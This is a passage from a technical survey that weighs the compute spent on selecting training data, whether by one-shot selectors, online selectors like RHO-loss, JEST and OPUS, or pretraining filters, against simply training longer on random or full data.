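The training runs took place on several machines, so their running times are not comparable. Liu and Han therefore did all their timing on one otherwise idle computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. They timed selection directly and estimated training time from ten timed epochs. A separate timing of full-data training differed from their estimates by less than 2%.

Each method could divide its budget between more data and more epochs. For example, 20 epochs on the full dataset take as much computation as 40 epochs on half of it or 200 epochs on a tenth. The study tried subsets from 5% to 100% with several training lengths each. At each budget, a method's result was its highest accuracy among the combinations that fit, averaged over three seeds. Scoring counted toward the same budget. Three selectors had no measured selection time, so Liu and Han counted it as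 zero.

The audit also compared the selectors with full-data training and repeated random sampling, which draws a new random subset for every epoch. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* (Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a baseline. One version doesn't repeat an image until all the others have been drawn. In that version, drawing 10% of the data for each of 200 epochs amounts to 20 passes over the full dataset, so the method is full-data training for fewer epochs.

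A shorter run needs its own learning-rate schedule. Training usually ends with a long stretch of smaller and smaller steps, which a run that stops early misses. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data per epoch, Okanovic and colleagues got 83.9% accuracy by stopping the standard schedule early and 91.7% by compressing the schedule to fit. A comparison using the uncompressed schedule would make short full-data runs look much worse than they are.

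Even without counting selection time, repeated random sampling beat the 22 selectors it was compared with. It reached 66% accuracy using 10% of ImageNet per epoch, 11 points above the best selector. The fastest selector took 250 minutes before training could start, and training took another 400. At 1% of the data per epoch, training took 40 minutes, so selection made the whole process about seven times as long.

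### Results at sixteen budgets

The table shows the winning method at each budget in Liu and Han's study and its lead, in percentage points, over the best selector that was not a form of random sampling. "Balanced" means class-balanced random sampling, and "repeated" means repeated random sampling.

| CIFAR-10 budget | Winner | Lead | Tiny ImageNet budget | Winner | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
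| 64 s | Balanced 70%, 14 epochs | 0.33 | 451 s | Repeated 70%, 14 epochs | 1.37 |
| 78 s | Balanced 70%, 14 epochs | 0.33 | 482 s | Full data, 10 epochs | 1.63 |
| 132 s | Full data, 20 epochs | 0.79 | 934 s | Full data, 20 epochs | 7.12 |
| 351 s | Full data, 20 epochs | 0.20 | 2,302 s | Full data, 20 epochs | 3.59 |
| 393 s | Full data, 60 epochs | 0.71 | 2,769 s | Repeated 70%, 86 epochs | 3.34 |
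| 653 s | Full data, 100 epochs | 0.75 | 4,605 s | Repeated 70%, 143 epochs | 3.57 |
| 653 s | Full data, 100 epochs | 0.75 | 4,606 s | Repeated 70%, 143 epochs | 1.31 |
| 913 s | Repeated 70%, 200 epochs | 0.47 | 6,445 s | Repeated 70%, 143 epochs | 0.66 |

Either full-data training or repeated random sampling performed best at 14 of the 16 budgets. The two methods are nearly the same, so the best use of almost any budget was to train on all the data for as long as time allowed.

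At the three lowest budgets on each dataset, none of the six timed selectors had enough budget to score the pool and then train, so only the three selectors whose scoring used none of the budget were compared there. Only the other ten budgets test whether better data can make up for the time spent on selection.

The sixteen wins also amount to fewer than sixteen independent results, because some budgets are nearly identical. Two of the Tiny ImageNet budgets differ by one second. The exact leads mean little, since that extra second reduced the lead from 3.57 points to 1.31, presumably because a better selector run then fit the budget.

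Full-data training's narrowest lead, 0.20 points on CIFAR-10 with a 351-second budget, probably understates its advantage. The study had no full-data run between 20 and 60 epochs, so the winning run used at most 132 seconds, although the budget allowed about 53 epochs.

Liu and Han checked how easily the results could change. When they resampled the three seeds, a selector won 12 of 216 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and none on Tiny ImageNet. They also varied every cost at random by up to 10%, and a selector then won at least one budget in 17% of the simulations for CIFAR-10 and 9% for Tiny ImageNet. If random sampling wins every comparison on CIFAR-10, that is therefore partly luck, but selectors still won very rarely.

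### ImageNet at 10 and 18 GPU-hours

On ImageNet, the study compared fewer combinations at two budgets, about 10 and 18 GPU-hours. Training on the full dataset for fewer epochs was the most accurate at both. The last row of the table comes from the smaller budget, and the others come from the larger one.

| Method | Data and epochs | Selection hours | Training hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
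| Full data | 100%, 44 epochs | 0 | 17.1 | 66.17% |
| Balanced random | 70%, 63 epochs | 0 | 17.4 | 65.83% |
| Herding | 50%, 59 epochs | 5.5 | 11.8 | 64.12% |
| Forgetting | 50%, 64 epochs | 4.6 | 12.8 | 63.24% |
| EL2N | 50%, 40 epochs | 9.1 | 8.0 | 61.30% |
| Full data, short run | 100%, 26 epochs | 0 | 10.1 | 64.77% |

Herding used almost a third of its time budget before training began. Even with that time excluded, Herding trained for longer than the short full-data run (11.8 hours against 10.1) and scored lower. The same is true of Forgetting.

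EL2N's scores took the longest to compute, although each of its scoring models trained for only one epoch. It needed ten of these models, and selection took as long as 23 ordinary epochs on the full dataset.

### What Herding's selection time would buy

Herding's largest gain among the timed combinations was on Tiny ImageNet at 10% of the data, where it scored 3.91 points higher than random sampling and took 2.65 times as long. Selection took 31 minutes and training on the subset for 200 epochs took about 19, calculated from the published timings.

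Liu and Han worked out that training on a random 14% of the pool would give the same accuracy as Herding. This would take about 25 minutes, half of Herding's total time. If the time Herding spends on selection were spent on training instead, the random subset could be 30% of the pool.

The break-even formula gives the same 30%. The scoring model trained on the full pool for 40 epochs and the final model trained for 200, so the random subset matched for compute is larger by 40/200, or 20% of the pool. Training the final model for 200 epochs makes scoring a smaller share of the total compute, but a gain of almost four points still did not make up for the compute spent on scoring.

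Results on the other datasets were similar. On CUB-200 at 30%, Herding gained 1.97 points. Random sampling would need about another 4% of the pool to match that gain, but the time Herding spent on selection was enough to train on another 32%. On ImageNet at 30%, Herding gained almost nothing, and its selection time was enough to train on another 16% of the pool.

These comparisons all use 200 epochs on a small fixed subset (90 on ImageNet), which is a poor use of the time. Herding's 10% subset of Tiny ImageNet reached about 39% accuracy in 49 minutes, while training on the full data for 60 epochs reached 65% in no more than 46 minutes. The full-data run used ten times as many different images as the Herding run, which repeated the same 10,000.

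### Why a smaller subset doesn't reduce the selection cost

A selector has to score the whole pool no matter how few images it keeps. Only the last step, picking the images, depends on the size of the subset.

Liu and Han measured Herding's selection time at four subset sizes and, for each dataset, fitted a straight line in f, the fraction of the pool that Herding keeps.

| Dataset | Selection time in seconds | Fixed share |
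|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 234 + 16f | 95.3% |
| CUB-200 | 378 + 2f | 99.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,839 + 4f | 99.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | 19,518 + 339f | 98.8% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the fitted line gives a selection time of 1,839 seconds for 5% of the images and 1,842 seconds for 70%, so choosing a smaller subset shortens training but barely shortens selection. At 5% of ImageNet, selection took 62% to 77% of the total time for the timed selectors.

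The fixed time that selection adds is hard to predict from another dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, Herding took about as long as 40 ordinary epochs, the number its scoring model trained for. On CUB-200 and ImageNet, selectors that used a similar scoring model took 21% to 52% longer than expected from their training epochs alone.

### Reusing a selected subset

A developer who trains several models can select one subset and use it for all of them. Let c be the selection cost, T(f) the cost of training on the subset, and T(1) the cost of training on the full dataset for the same number of epochs. Training K models on the subset costs c + K × T(f), while training them on the full dataset costs K × T(1). The two are equal at

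K* = c / (T(1) − T(f))

For Herding at 10% of Tiny ImageNet, selection takes 31 minutes, full training about 152 and subset training 19. K* is therefore 31/(152 − 19), or 0.23. A value below 1 means that selection saves time even when only one model is trained. For the four selectors in this calculation, at 10% and 30% of the data, K* was between 0.07 and 0.31.

But this only shows that training on less data is faster. Training K models on a random subset of the same size takes K × T(f), with no selection time. The selector adds c/K per model, which shrinks with each reuse but never reaches zero, so only higher accuracy can justify using it over random sampling at the same subset size.

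Sharing a subset among several models can, however, make the higher accuracy worth the selection time. In the Tiny ImageNet example, the time spent on selection could instead train one model on an additional 20% of the pool, but only an additional 4% per model when five models share the subset. Random sampling needs about 4% more to match Herding, so the break-even point is around five models. This holds only if the developer insists on small fixed subsets, because short runs on the full data would still be far more accurate.

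The gain also has to carry over to the later models. Liu and Han trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on subsets chosen with ResNet-18. At 10% of Tiny ImageNet, Herding's subset beat plain random sampling by 5.1 points. On CIFAR-10, Herding's gain was 2.0 points, slightly less than the 2.2 from balancing the classes alone, and Forgetting scored 26 points below random sampling.

### Making selection cheaper or free

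Liu and Han recalculated the results with Herding's selection time set to zero, to separate the effect of that time from the quality of the chosen images. The winner stayed the same in all sixteen comparisons. At these budgets, training on Herding's subsets did not produce a more accurate model than training on random subsets or the full data, even with selection time excluded.

A scoring model that takes less time to train could still help Herding when the subset size is fixed. On Tiny ImageNet, Liu and Han trained Herding's scoring model for 10 epochs instead of 40, with no loss of accuracy. If this cut total selection time to a quarter, the time saved by skipping selection would be enough to train on 5% of the pool instead of 20%. Random sampling needs about 4% to match Herding, so the two methods would be nearly level.

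The study also includes a pilot in which Herding scanned only a random part of the pool. Scanning half of Tiny ImageNet kept 92% of Herding's advantage over random sampling for a 5% subset, and 73% for a 10% subset. Scanning a fifth reduced selection time from 3,876 seconds to 841. These times come from ordinary runs, so they are not comparable with the 1,839 seconds above. For the 10% subset, scanning half the pool would still take as long as training on another 10% of random data, while random sampling would need only about another 3% to match the remaining gain.

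Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *Selection via Proxy*, had earlier reduced the scoring time by using a much smaller network. On CIFAR-10, they used Forgetting to remove half of the images and then trained the 164-layer ResNet-164 on the rest. Scoring with ResNet-164 itself took 218 minutes and brought the total to 340, longer than training on all the data. Scoring with the 20-layer ResNet-20 took 24 minutes and brought the total to 142, about 1.6 times faster than full training. The error was 5.2%, compared with 5.1% for the full dataset.

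This may be a case where selection narrowly wins. Coleman and colleagues compared their method with a full-length run on all the data, not with a shorter run of 142 minutes. In the later study by Liu and Han, cutting full-data training on CIFAR-10 from 200 epochs to 100 lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. Cutting it to 63% of the usual length, which would match the 142 minutes, might lose somewhat less, but probably more than the 0.1 points lost with the small scoring model. The two studies used different networks, and Liu and Han did not test Selection via Proxy, so nobody has made this comparison directly.

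On ImageNet the method did worse. When ResNet-18 chose 60% of the images for ResNet-50, the error was 27.1%, compared with 28.0% for a random 60% and 25.8% for a random 80%. Coleman and colleagues estimate that using ResNet-18 in place of ResNet-50 gives a speed-up of at most about 2.7 times. Training the scoring model would therefore take at least about 37% of the time of a full ResNet-50 run, which is more than the extra time needed to train on a random 80% instead of 60%.

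### How far the results extend

The study is a preprint, and its main results come from one small network. All methods used the same training settings, which were poor for short runs. In one check with balanced random sampling, halving the learning rate raised accuracy from 81.8% to 87.8%, a far larger effect than any selector had at the CIFAR-10 budgets. Tuning each method separately might change some close results.

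Liu and Han also excluded scoring models pretrained on other data because they wanted to measure selection alone, and a model pretrained on ImageNet would bring in outside knowledge. But many developers already have a pretrained model, and scoring with it would take one pass over the pool instead of 40 epochs of training. The zero-cost test shows that Herding would still lose if its choices stayed the same, but it can't show whether better vectors would lead to better choices.

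*Selectivity Drives Efficiency* (2026) reports a larger saving in visual place recognition, where a model identifies the location in a photograph. Removing 71% of the training data reduced training time from 19.2 hours to 3.9, with almost no change in accuracy. On a smaller dataset, removing 30% reduced total time, including selection, from 3.5 hours to 2.8. Both baselines were full-length runs on all the data. A harder test would compare each subset with a full-data run whose schedule was compressed to the same total time.

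None of the datasets contain language. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist of labeled images for the same task as the test, so a random sample is already relevant. In instruction tuning, Ivison and colleagues got their gains by picking the few relevant examples out of a pool made up mostly of other material. The image results are strong evidence against spending compute to rank a pool that already fits the task, but they are little evidence about other pools.

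## Choosing examples during training

Unlike a one-shot selector, an online selector keeps scoring throughout training. At every step, the developer draws a batch of random candidates, scores them, and trains only on the highest-scoring ones. This keeps the scores current, but every update requires compute for scoring, so training longer doesn't reduce scoring's share of the total compute.

In tests on small language models, two well-known online methods failed to beat random sampling even when the compute used for scoring was not counted. On large, noisy collections of captioned images, newer methods have reduced total compute, though by less than they reduced the number of training steps.

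### The overhead per update

Suppose the developer draws r candidates for every example that the model trains on. Scoring takes one forward pass per candidate. (In reinforcement learning it can require generating whole answers, which takes far more.) With a scoring model of M parameters and a trained model of N, the 2N and 6N rules give the compute per update, relative to an ordinary update:

1 + r × M/(3N)

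The selector breaks even if it reaches the same result with fewer updates by the same factor.

| Candidates per training example | Compute per update, M = N | Updates it must save | Compute per update, M = N/10 | Updates it must save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 40% | 1.07 | 6% |
| 5 | 2.67 | 63% | 1.17 | 14% |
| 10 | 4.33 | 77% | 1.33 | 25% |

If the trained model does its own scoring, the developer can reuse the forward pass on the kept examples for the update. That lowers the figure to (2 + r)/3, or 1.33 for two candidates.

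Pool size does not appear in the formula, because the developer scores only the drawn examples. This suits pretraining, where the pool may hold far more text than the model will train on.

### Selective backpropagation and RHO-loss

Selective backpropagation concentrates on examples with a high loss. It ranks each candidate's loss among recent losses and keeps the candidate with a probability equal to its percentile raised to a power β. With β = 1, an example at the 90th percentile has a 90% chance of being kept and one at the 20th has a 20% chance. On average, it then keeps half of the candidates, so r is 2. With β = 2, it keeps a third.

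A high loss can also mean that an example is mislabeled or garbled, and no amount of training on it will help. RHO-loss (short for reducible holdout loss) tries to exclude such examples with a reference model, trained beforehand on held-out data:

score(x) = current model's loss on x − reference model's loss on x

A garbled text might have a loss of 6.0 under the current model and 5.9 under the reference model, for a score of 0.1. A text that the current model has already learned might have a loss of 1.0 under both, for a score of 0. If the losses are 4.0 and 2.5, the score is 1.5, and the example is probably worth training on.

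RHO-loss requires extra compute for three steps: training the reference model, running it once over the training data, and running the current model over the candidates at every training step. Several training runs can share the results of the first two, but each run must score its own candidates.

### Language models at equal time

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested both methods on a BERT-style language model with 120 million parameters. They gave every method the same budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours. To compare runs from different machines, they multiplied the number of training steps by the time per step on one reference machine with an RTX 3090 graphics card.

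They also fitted each method's learning-rate schedule to its budget. Several earlier papers had measured the baseline when the new method finished, partway through the baseline's schedule, which makes the baseline look worse than it is.

Both selectors drew about two candidates per training example, because larger candidate batches did worse in tuning. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

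| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| Selective backpropagation | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| RHO-loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

Random sampling led at every budget, although at 24 hours its lead was within the variation between seeds. On SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks, the differences were too small to favor any method. Neither selector improved the validation loss on any of three text collections.

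With two candidates per training example, a selector makes about 60% as many updates as random sampling in the same time. In 24 hours, it makes as many updates as random sampling makes in about 14 hours. Both selectors reached about the same score after 24 hours as random sampling did after 12, so the selected examples seem to have been no more useful than random ones.

To check this directly, Kaddour and colleagues repeated the 12-hour comparison without counting selection time, so that each selector made as many updates as the baseline. Selective backpropagation took about 1.7 times the normal training time, as the formula predicts. RHO-loss, this time with ten candidates per training example, took about 5.3 times, somewhat more than the predicted 4.3.

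| Method | Actual time | Validation loss | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 12 hours | 2.21 | 77.8 |
| Selective backpropagation | about 20 hours | 2.23 | 77.9 |
| RHO-loss | about 64 hours | 2.19 | 77.2 |

Overhead alone does not explain these methods' failure. At equal updates, selective backpropagation matched random sampling, and RHO-loss had a slightly better validation loss but a lower GLUE score. Training with random sampling for 24 hours instead of 12 lowered the loss from 2.21 to 2.10. At that rate, random sampling would need about two extra hours to achieve the 0.02 improvement that took RHO-loss about 52 extra hours.

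Even these results overstate RHO-loss's performance, because Kaddour and colleagues did not count the time spent training the reference model, reasoning that many runs could share it. The reference model had the same architecture as the trained model, and for the web-text corpus they give its training time as 6 hours in one place and 12 in another. Counting that time in a single 12-hour run would have used half or all of the budget.

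The study covers only small models trained for at most a day. Its reference models were trained on a held-out part of the same corpus. They could help identify learnable text, but their training data was no cleaner or more relevant than the data used to train the main model.

### Why half the updates saved a quarter of the compute

Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, looked for a way to make scores like RHO-loss save at least as much compute as they take to calculate. RHO-loss requires the current model to score every candidate, so a smaller reference model removes only part of the compute used for scoring. In one of their tests on image classification, RHO-loss with a tiny reference model did not reduce the number of updates needed and used 79% more compute than random sampling.

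They therefore took the large model out of the scoring. A small "online" model trains alongside it on the same selected examples and stands in for it in the formula:

score(x) = small online model's loss on x − small reference model's loss on x

This resembles Selection via Proxy, which scored images with a smaller network before training, except that here the scores change as training goes on.

The paper's summary reports 46% fewer updates for image classification and 51% fewer for models that match images with captions, but a saving of at most 25% in total compute. The largest savings in updates and in compute come from different runs. The table breaks down the compute for two of the caption-matching runs, with the random baseline set to 100. The entries are calculated from the published model sizes and savings, and the totals match the published ones.

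| Compute spent on | Scoring models as large as the trained model | Scoring models with 1/14 of its compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the main model | 49 | 57 |
| Scoring candidates | 65 | 6 |
| Training the online model | 49 | 4 |
| Training the reference model | 100 | 7 |
| Total | 263 | 74 |

The large scoring models cut training updates by 51%, but the whole process used 2.6 times as much compute as random sampling. The small ones cut updates by 43% and total compute by 26%. The 51% cut in updates and the saving in compute therefore came from different selectors.

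Scoring models can also be too small. For a larger image classifier, scoring models with about a quarter of its compute saved 31% of the updates, but by the same accounting, training with them would use roughly 40% more total compute than random sampling. Those with 1/47 of its compute saved 26% of the updates and would reduce total compute by about 20%. The smallest saved 16% of the updates and would reduce total compute by about 16%.

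Some of the published savings depend on which compute is counted. In a test on half of the classification data, training with small scoring models took 18% fewer updates and, according to Evans and colleagues, 3% less compute. The compute figure appears to leave out the training of the online model. With that included, the method uses about 3% more compute.

The savings depended heavily on the reference model's training data. When the main model trained on ALIGN, a noisy collection of 1.8 billion captioned images, it reached the baseline's ImageNet accuracy in 23% fewer updates with a reference model also trained on ALIGN, and in 48% fewer with one trained on LTIP, a smaller collection with better captions. When the main model trained on LTIP, a reference model trained on ALIGN saved no updates.

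Much of the benefit therefore came from cleaner data that the random baseline did not have. When the reference model and the main model used the same collection, the savings on ImageNet were 23% for ALIGN and 16% for LTIP. Those runs used full-size scoring models. Even with the small scoring models in the table, the method would have to save about 21% of updates to break even, so with equal access to data it would have been close to breaking even. A larger main model would lower the break-even point, because the scoring models would use a smaller share of the total compute.

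### JEST and the cost of the reference model

Models that match images with captions learn by comparing each image with its own caption and with the other captions in the batch. An example's loss therefore depends on which other examples are in the batch. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) used this dependence in a follow-up, *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, to develop JEST, a method that chooses whole batches instead of separate examples.

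At each step, the developer draws 163,840 candidates and keeps 32,768, chosen in 16 rounds of 2,048. In each round, a candidate is more likely to be picked if it has a large gap between the current model's loss and the reference model's loss, given the examples already in the batch. The current model processes each candidate only once, because the vectors from that pass are enough to calculate the loss for any combination of candidates.

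If the developer scores five candidates per training example, reuses the forward passes, and has already stored the reference model's vectors for the dataset, an update takes 2.33 times the normal compute. Without the stored vectors, it takes 4 times as much as normal.

Flexi-JEST, a lower-compute version, scores the candidates at low image resolution, which takes 28% of the usual compute. It also trains on half of each selected batch at low resolution, so that the model learns to handle such images. Together these changes reduce the compute per update to 1.10 times the normal amount.

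The main comparison is with SigLIP, a model trained on 40 billion randomly sampled examples. Evans and colleagues claim up to 13 times fewer training steps with JEST and 10 times less compute with Flexi-JEST. They calculate total compute by multiplying the number of examples by the compute per update, which leaves out the reference model. They list a reference model trained on 5 billion examples, and if the developer has to train such a model for the purpose, it adds 12.5% of SigLIP's compute. The plus signs in the table mark versions whose reference model was trained on the larger of two curated collections.

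| Method | Training examples | Published compute | With the reference model | Average score against SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 100% | 100% | – |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | 23% | 36% | +2.8 |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | 11% | 24% | +0.9 |

The saving for Flexi-JEST++ falls from ninefold to about fourfold, which is still far more than any selector discussed so far has achieved. Part of this saving comes from low-resolution training, which reduces the compute for training on a batch to 64% of normal. Evans and colleagues found that, at equal compute, low-resolution training improved random sampling too, but Flexi-JEST kept a clear lead as long as at least a quarter of the batch was low-resolution.

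Savings were much smaller in shorter runs. The next table shows how many examples JEST needed to match a run on 3 billion randomly sampled examples, and what that amounts to once scoring is counted.

| Candidates discarded | Examples needed | Compute per update | Equivalent random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 billion | 1.33 | 2.67 billion |
| 80% | 1 billion | 2.33 | 2.33 billion |
| 90% | 0.67 billion | 4.00 | 2.67 billion |

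At best, JEST trained on a third as many examples as random sampling and saved 22% of the compute. Training the reference model on 1 billion examples, roughly the point where further training stopped helping, would use more compute than JEST saved in a single run. The comparison slightly disadvantages JEST because it reached these points partway through its learning-rate schedule, and a run planned to end there might have needed fewer examples.

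The advantage over SigLIP is probably larger because random sampling gains little from its last billions of examples, and because the reference model was trained on about 600 million extra curated pairs. The reference model was better than SigLIP at matching images with captions but worse on average over eight tests. JEST++ beat both on that average, so selection did more than copy the reference model. A random baseline that included the curated pairs in its training data would show how much of the lead depends on them.

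### OPUS and its eightfold saving

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, a different group from the one behind CAP, brought online selection back to language-model pretraining. OPUS scores a candidate by the update it would cause, much as LESS does, but it recomputes the scores at every step:

score(z) = η × (u(z) · g) − η² × (u(z) · sum of updates already chosen)

Here u(z) is the update from candidate z after the training algorithm rescales its gradient, g is the gradient on a set of target documents, and η is the learning rate. The second term lowers the score of a candidate that would repeat what the batch already contains. OPUS then picks candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, because the target gradient comes from only a few documents and is noisy.

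OPUS uses two shortcuts to keep the computation for scoring manageable. In most layers, an example's gradient is the product of two much smaller parts, the layer's input and the error passed back from later layers. OPUS uses these parts to compute a compressed gradient of 8,192 numbers without building the full one. It also scores only 512 tokens of each candidate, while the training sequences for GPT-2 XL, the larger of its two GPT-2 models, have 6,144.

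Wang and colleagues put the compute added by OPUS at 4.7%, but a rough count for GPT-2 XL gives about 11%. If OPUS keeps half of the candidates, it scores 1,024 tokens for every 6,144 it trains on. Scoring a token takes two-thirds as much compute as training on one, because scoring skips the weight gradients. The same count gives about 3% for GPT-2 Large, which trained on sequences four times as long.

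GPT-2 XL averaged 41.75 on ten benchmarks when trained on 30 billion tokens of web text with OPUS, and 40.29 when trained on the same number of tokens with random sampling. The paper calls such comparisons compute-matched, but they match only the number of tokens used for updates and treat scoring as a separate overhead. The claim of an eightfold saving in computation is based on a chart of accuracy against training tokens. Adding the scoring overhead, at either estimate, would still leave a saving of more than sevenfold.

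Finding the target documents could add far more to the total compute. Wang and colleagues ran an embedding model over the 3-trillion-token pretraining corpus and took the documents most similar to the benchmarks' validation questions, up to 30 million tokens. If they embedded the whole corpus, as their description suggests, even a model one-tenth the size of GPT-2 XL would have used over three times as much compute as the 30-billion-token training run. For a single run, the eightfold saving would shrink to less than twofold. Searching a small random part of the corpus would avoid most of this extra compute, and several runs could share the result.

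The similarity search also gives OPUS information about the benchmarks the model will be tested on, which random sampling lacks. None of the static filters in the comparison uses these similarity scores to pick training documents. A filter that did would need no scoring during training, and it would separate the benefit of using benchmark information from the benefit of choosing again at every step.

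## Filtering web text and image data for pretraining

Most developers who filter pretraining data score the corpus once, before training starts, instead of at every update as OPUS does. Scoring often takes a small share of the compute because the scoring model can be far smaller than the trained model, the training run is long, and many models can train on the same filtered corpus. But the same scoring can take more compute than a small training run. In the cases below, scoring takes between 1% and almost 300% of the compute of one training run, and some large published savings shrink when scoring is counted.

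### The scoring share with a small classifier

By the 2N and 6N rules, one pass over the pool takes the following share of the compute used for training:

scoring ÷ training = M / (3 × N × E × f)

Suppose a developer keeps 10% of a corpus and trains once on that portion. If the model being trained also does the scoring, scoring takes 3.3 times as much compute as training. Scoring with a 110-million-parameter classifier instead adds 5% to the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.5% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

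Many developers use an even smaller classifier called fastText, which averages stored vectors for the words in a document and applies one linear formula to the average. It runs on CPUs and adds almost no FLOPs.

### Safety filtering for under 1% of training compute

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their pipeline first searches every document for a list of technical terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, scores the rest, and the pipeline removes those rated as risky.

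Training on 550 billion tokens took 3.14 × 10^22 FLOPs. The most compute-intensive version of the filter took 2.62 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 0.83% of that.

| Job | FLOPs | Share of filtering compute |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10^19 | 17% |
| Generating synthetic examples with Llama 3.3 70B | 1.33 × 10^20 | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 × 10^18 | 2% |
| Classifying pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10^19 | 26% |
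| Classifying documents for the final training stage | 7.8 × 10^18 | 3% |

About two-thirds of the filtering compute went into producing the classifier's training examples, and that amount would not grow with a larger corpus. Without the keyword search, the classifier would have had to process every document, raising the total to roughly 3.5% of training compute if the documents are of similar length.

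The 0.83% figure depends on how training compute is counted. O'Brien and colleagues used 8.3 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6, mainly because their memory-saving setting repeats part of the forward pass. Under the 6N rule, the figure would be 1.2%.

Filtering's share may be much larger when measured in processor time than in FLOPs. The filtering run used 80 H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 H100-hours. If training ran at 40% of an H100's maximum speed, it took about 22,000 H100-hours, so filtering added around 13%. At the same speed, the classifier alone would need only about 50 H100-hours. Keyword search and data handling, which are not included in the FLOP count, probably account for much of the difference. A developer could avoid much of this GPU time by running the keyword search on a cluster without GPUs.

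The filtering was meant to remove knowledge of dangerous biology. The compute it used could have trained the unfiltered model on about 4.6 billion more tokens, but that would not have reduced this knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 43% to 35%. The average on four general benchmarks was 57.4% with filtering and 56.1% without.

### How a large judge trains a small classifier

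Running a large language model over trillions of tokens would take too much compute, so developers use it on a sample and train a small model to imitate it.

1. The large model rates a random sample of documents.
2. The developer trains a small classifier to predict these ratings from the text.
3. The classifier scores the whole corpus, and the developer keeps the documents above some threshold.

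FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face released in 2024, is the best-known example of filtered web text. Llama 3 70B rated about 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. A classifier built on a small embedding model then scored about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6,000 H100-hours. Pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher made up the final dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens. Scoring the whole corpus with Llama 3 70B would have taken about 1.5 million H100-hours at 40% of the GPUs' maximum speed.

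QuRating, which Wettig and colleagues published in the same year, used a larger imitating model. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of texts, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned from these comparisons to score individual texts. The researchers scored 260 billion tokens, selected 30 billion and trained another 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. By the formula, scoring took 2.9 times as much compute as that training run. The compute for scoring and training combined would have been enough to train the same model on 117 billion randomly chosen tokens instead of 30 billion selected ones.

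The FineWeb-Edu classifier is about a twelfth the size of the QuRating model, and many developers have used the data it selected. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that developed the Fisher-guided selector) drew 64% of the data for its first pretraining phase from FineWeb-Edu. That data had already been scored, and the paper's cost figures do not include the scoring.

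### MobileLLM-R1: 6,800 hours to choose a mixture

MobileLLM-R1 is a family of small reasoning models with up to 950 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues itemize the processor time they spent on choosing its data:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Choosing small representative samples | 200 |
| Estimating influence for pretraining | 5,100 |
| Estimating influence for mid-training | 1,100 |
| Training without one dataset at a time | 400 |
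| All data selection | 6,800 |
| All model training | 38,600 |

Data selection took about 15% of the combined total. Influence estimates accounted for 91% of the selection time, although for pretraining they covered only about 10,000 examples from each dataset. To make these estimates, the researchers trained separate models on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and computed gradient-based scores at ten checkpoints. They used the scores to set how much to draw from each dataset. Ranking every document, as an ordinary filter does, would have taken far longer.

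The 15% may be slightly too high. The total includes 600 GPU-hours for post-training, but the training schedule lists 128 processors for about two and a half days in that stage, or nearly 7,700 GPU-hours. With the higher figure, data selection's share of the total falls to about 13%.

Zhao and colleagues found that models trained on their mixture predicted mathematics, code and general-knowledge benchmarks better than models trained on the same number of uniformly sampled tokens. Pretraining on 4 trillion tokens took about 28,000 GPU-hours, so 6,800 more hours would have been enough to train on almost another trillion tokens, but no baseline received these extra tokens.

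### When one forward pass costs more than training

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) introduces NAG, which selects documents by the neurons they activate. Scoring 150 billion tokens took 192 H100-hours, which the paper calls acceptable compared with the compute needed for pretraining. But scoring probably took more time than training the models in the paper's main experiment.

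The method runs an existing model, Qwen3 1.7B, over each document. In each layer, it records the 20 neurons that contribute most to the layer's output, about 0.3% of the total. It does the same for examples of a target task. The score of document c is

score(c) = average over layers of: average of w(k) over the 20 neurons k recorded for c

where w(k) is the share of target examples that have neuron k among their own 20. If the neurons recorded for a document appear in 40% of the target examples on average, the document scores 0.4.

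For each of six benchmarks, the researchers kept the best 30 billion tokens and trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on them. Accuracy averaged 49.8%, compared with 44.9% for 30 billion random tokens. The methods NAG was compared with needed, on average, between 1.27 and 2.42 times as much training compute to reach the same accuracy. These ratios don't include the compute used for scoring.

If the developer scored the pool for just one model, NAG would have to save the amount of training compute shown in the table to break even.

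| Trained model | Tokens scored | Tokens kept | Scoring model | Scoring ÷ training | Saving needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 150 billion | 30 billion | 1.7B | 2.4 | 3.4 times |
| 1.2B | 150 billion | 30 billion | 0.6B | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 7B | 500 billion | 100 billion | 1.7B | 0.4 | 1.4 times |

In the first row, even the highest average saving, 2.42 times, is too small, so random sampling with the same total compute would probably have done better. Measured in hours, the result is close to a tie. The training run would take about 150 H100-hours at 40% of maximum speed, and NAG would need a saving of about 2.3 times to match random sampling.

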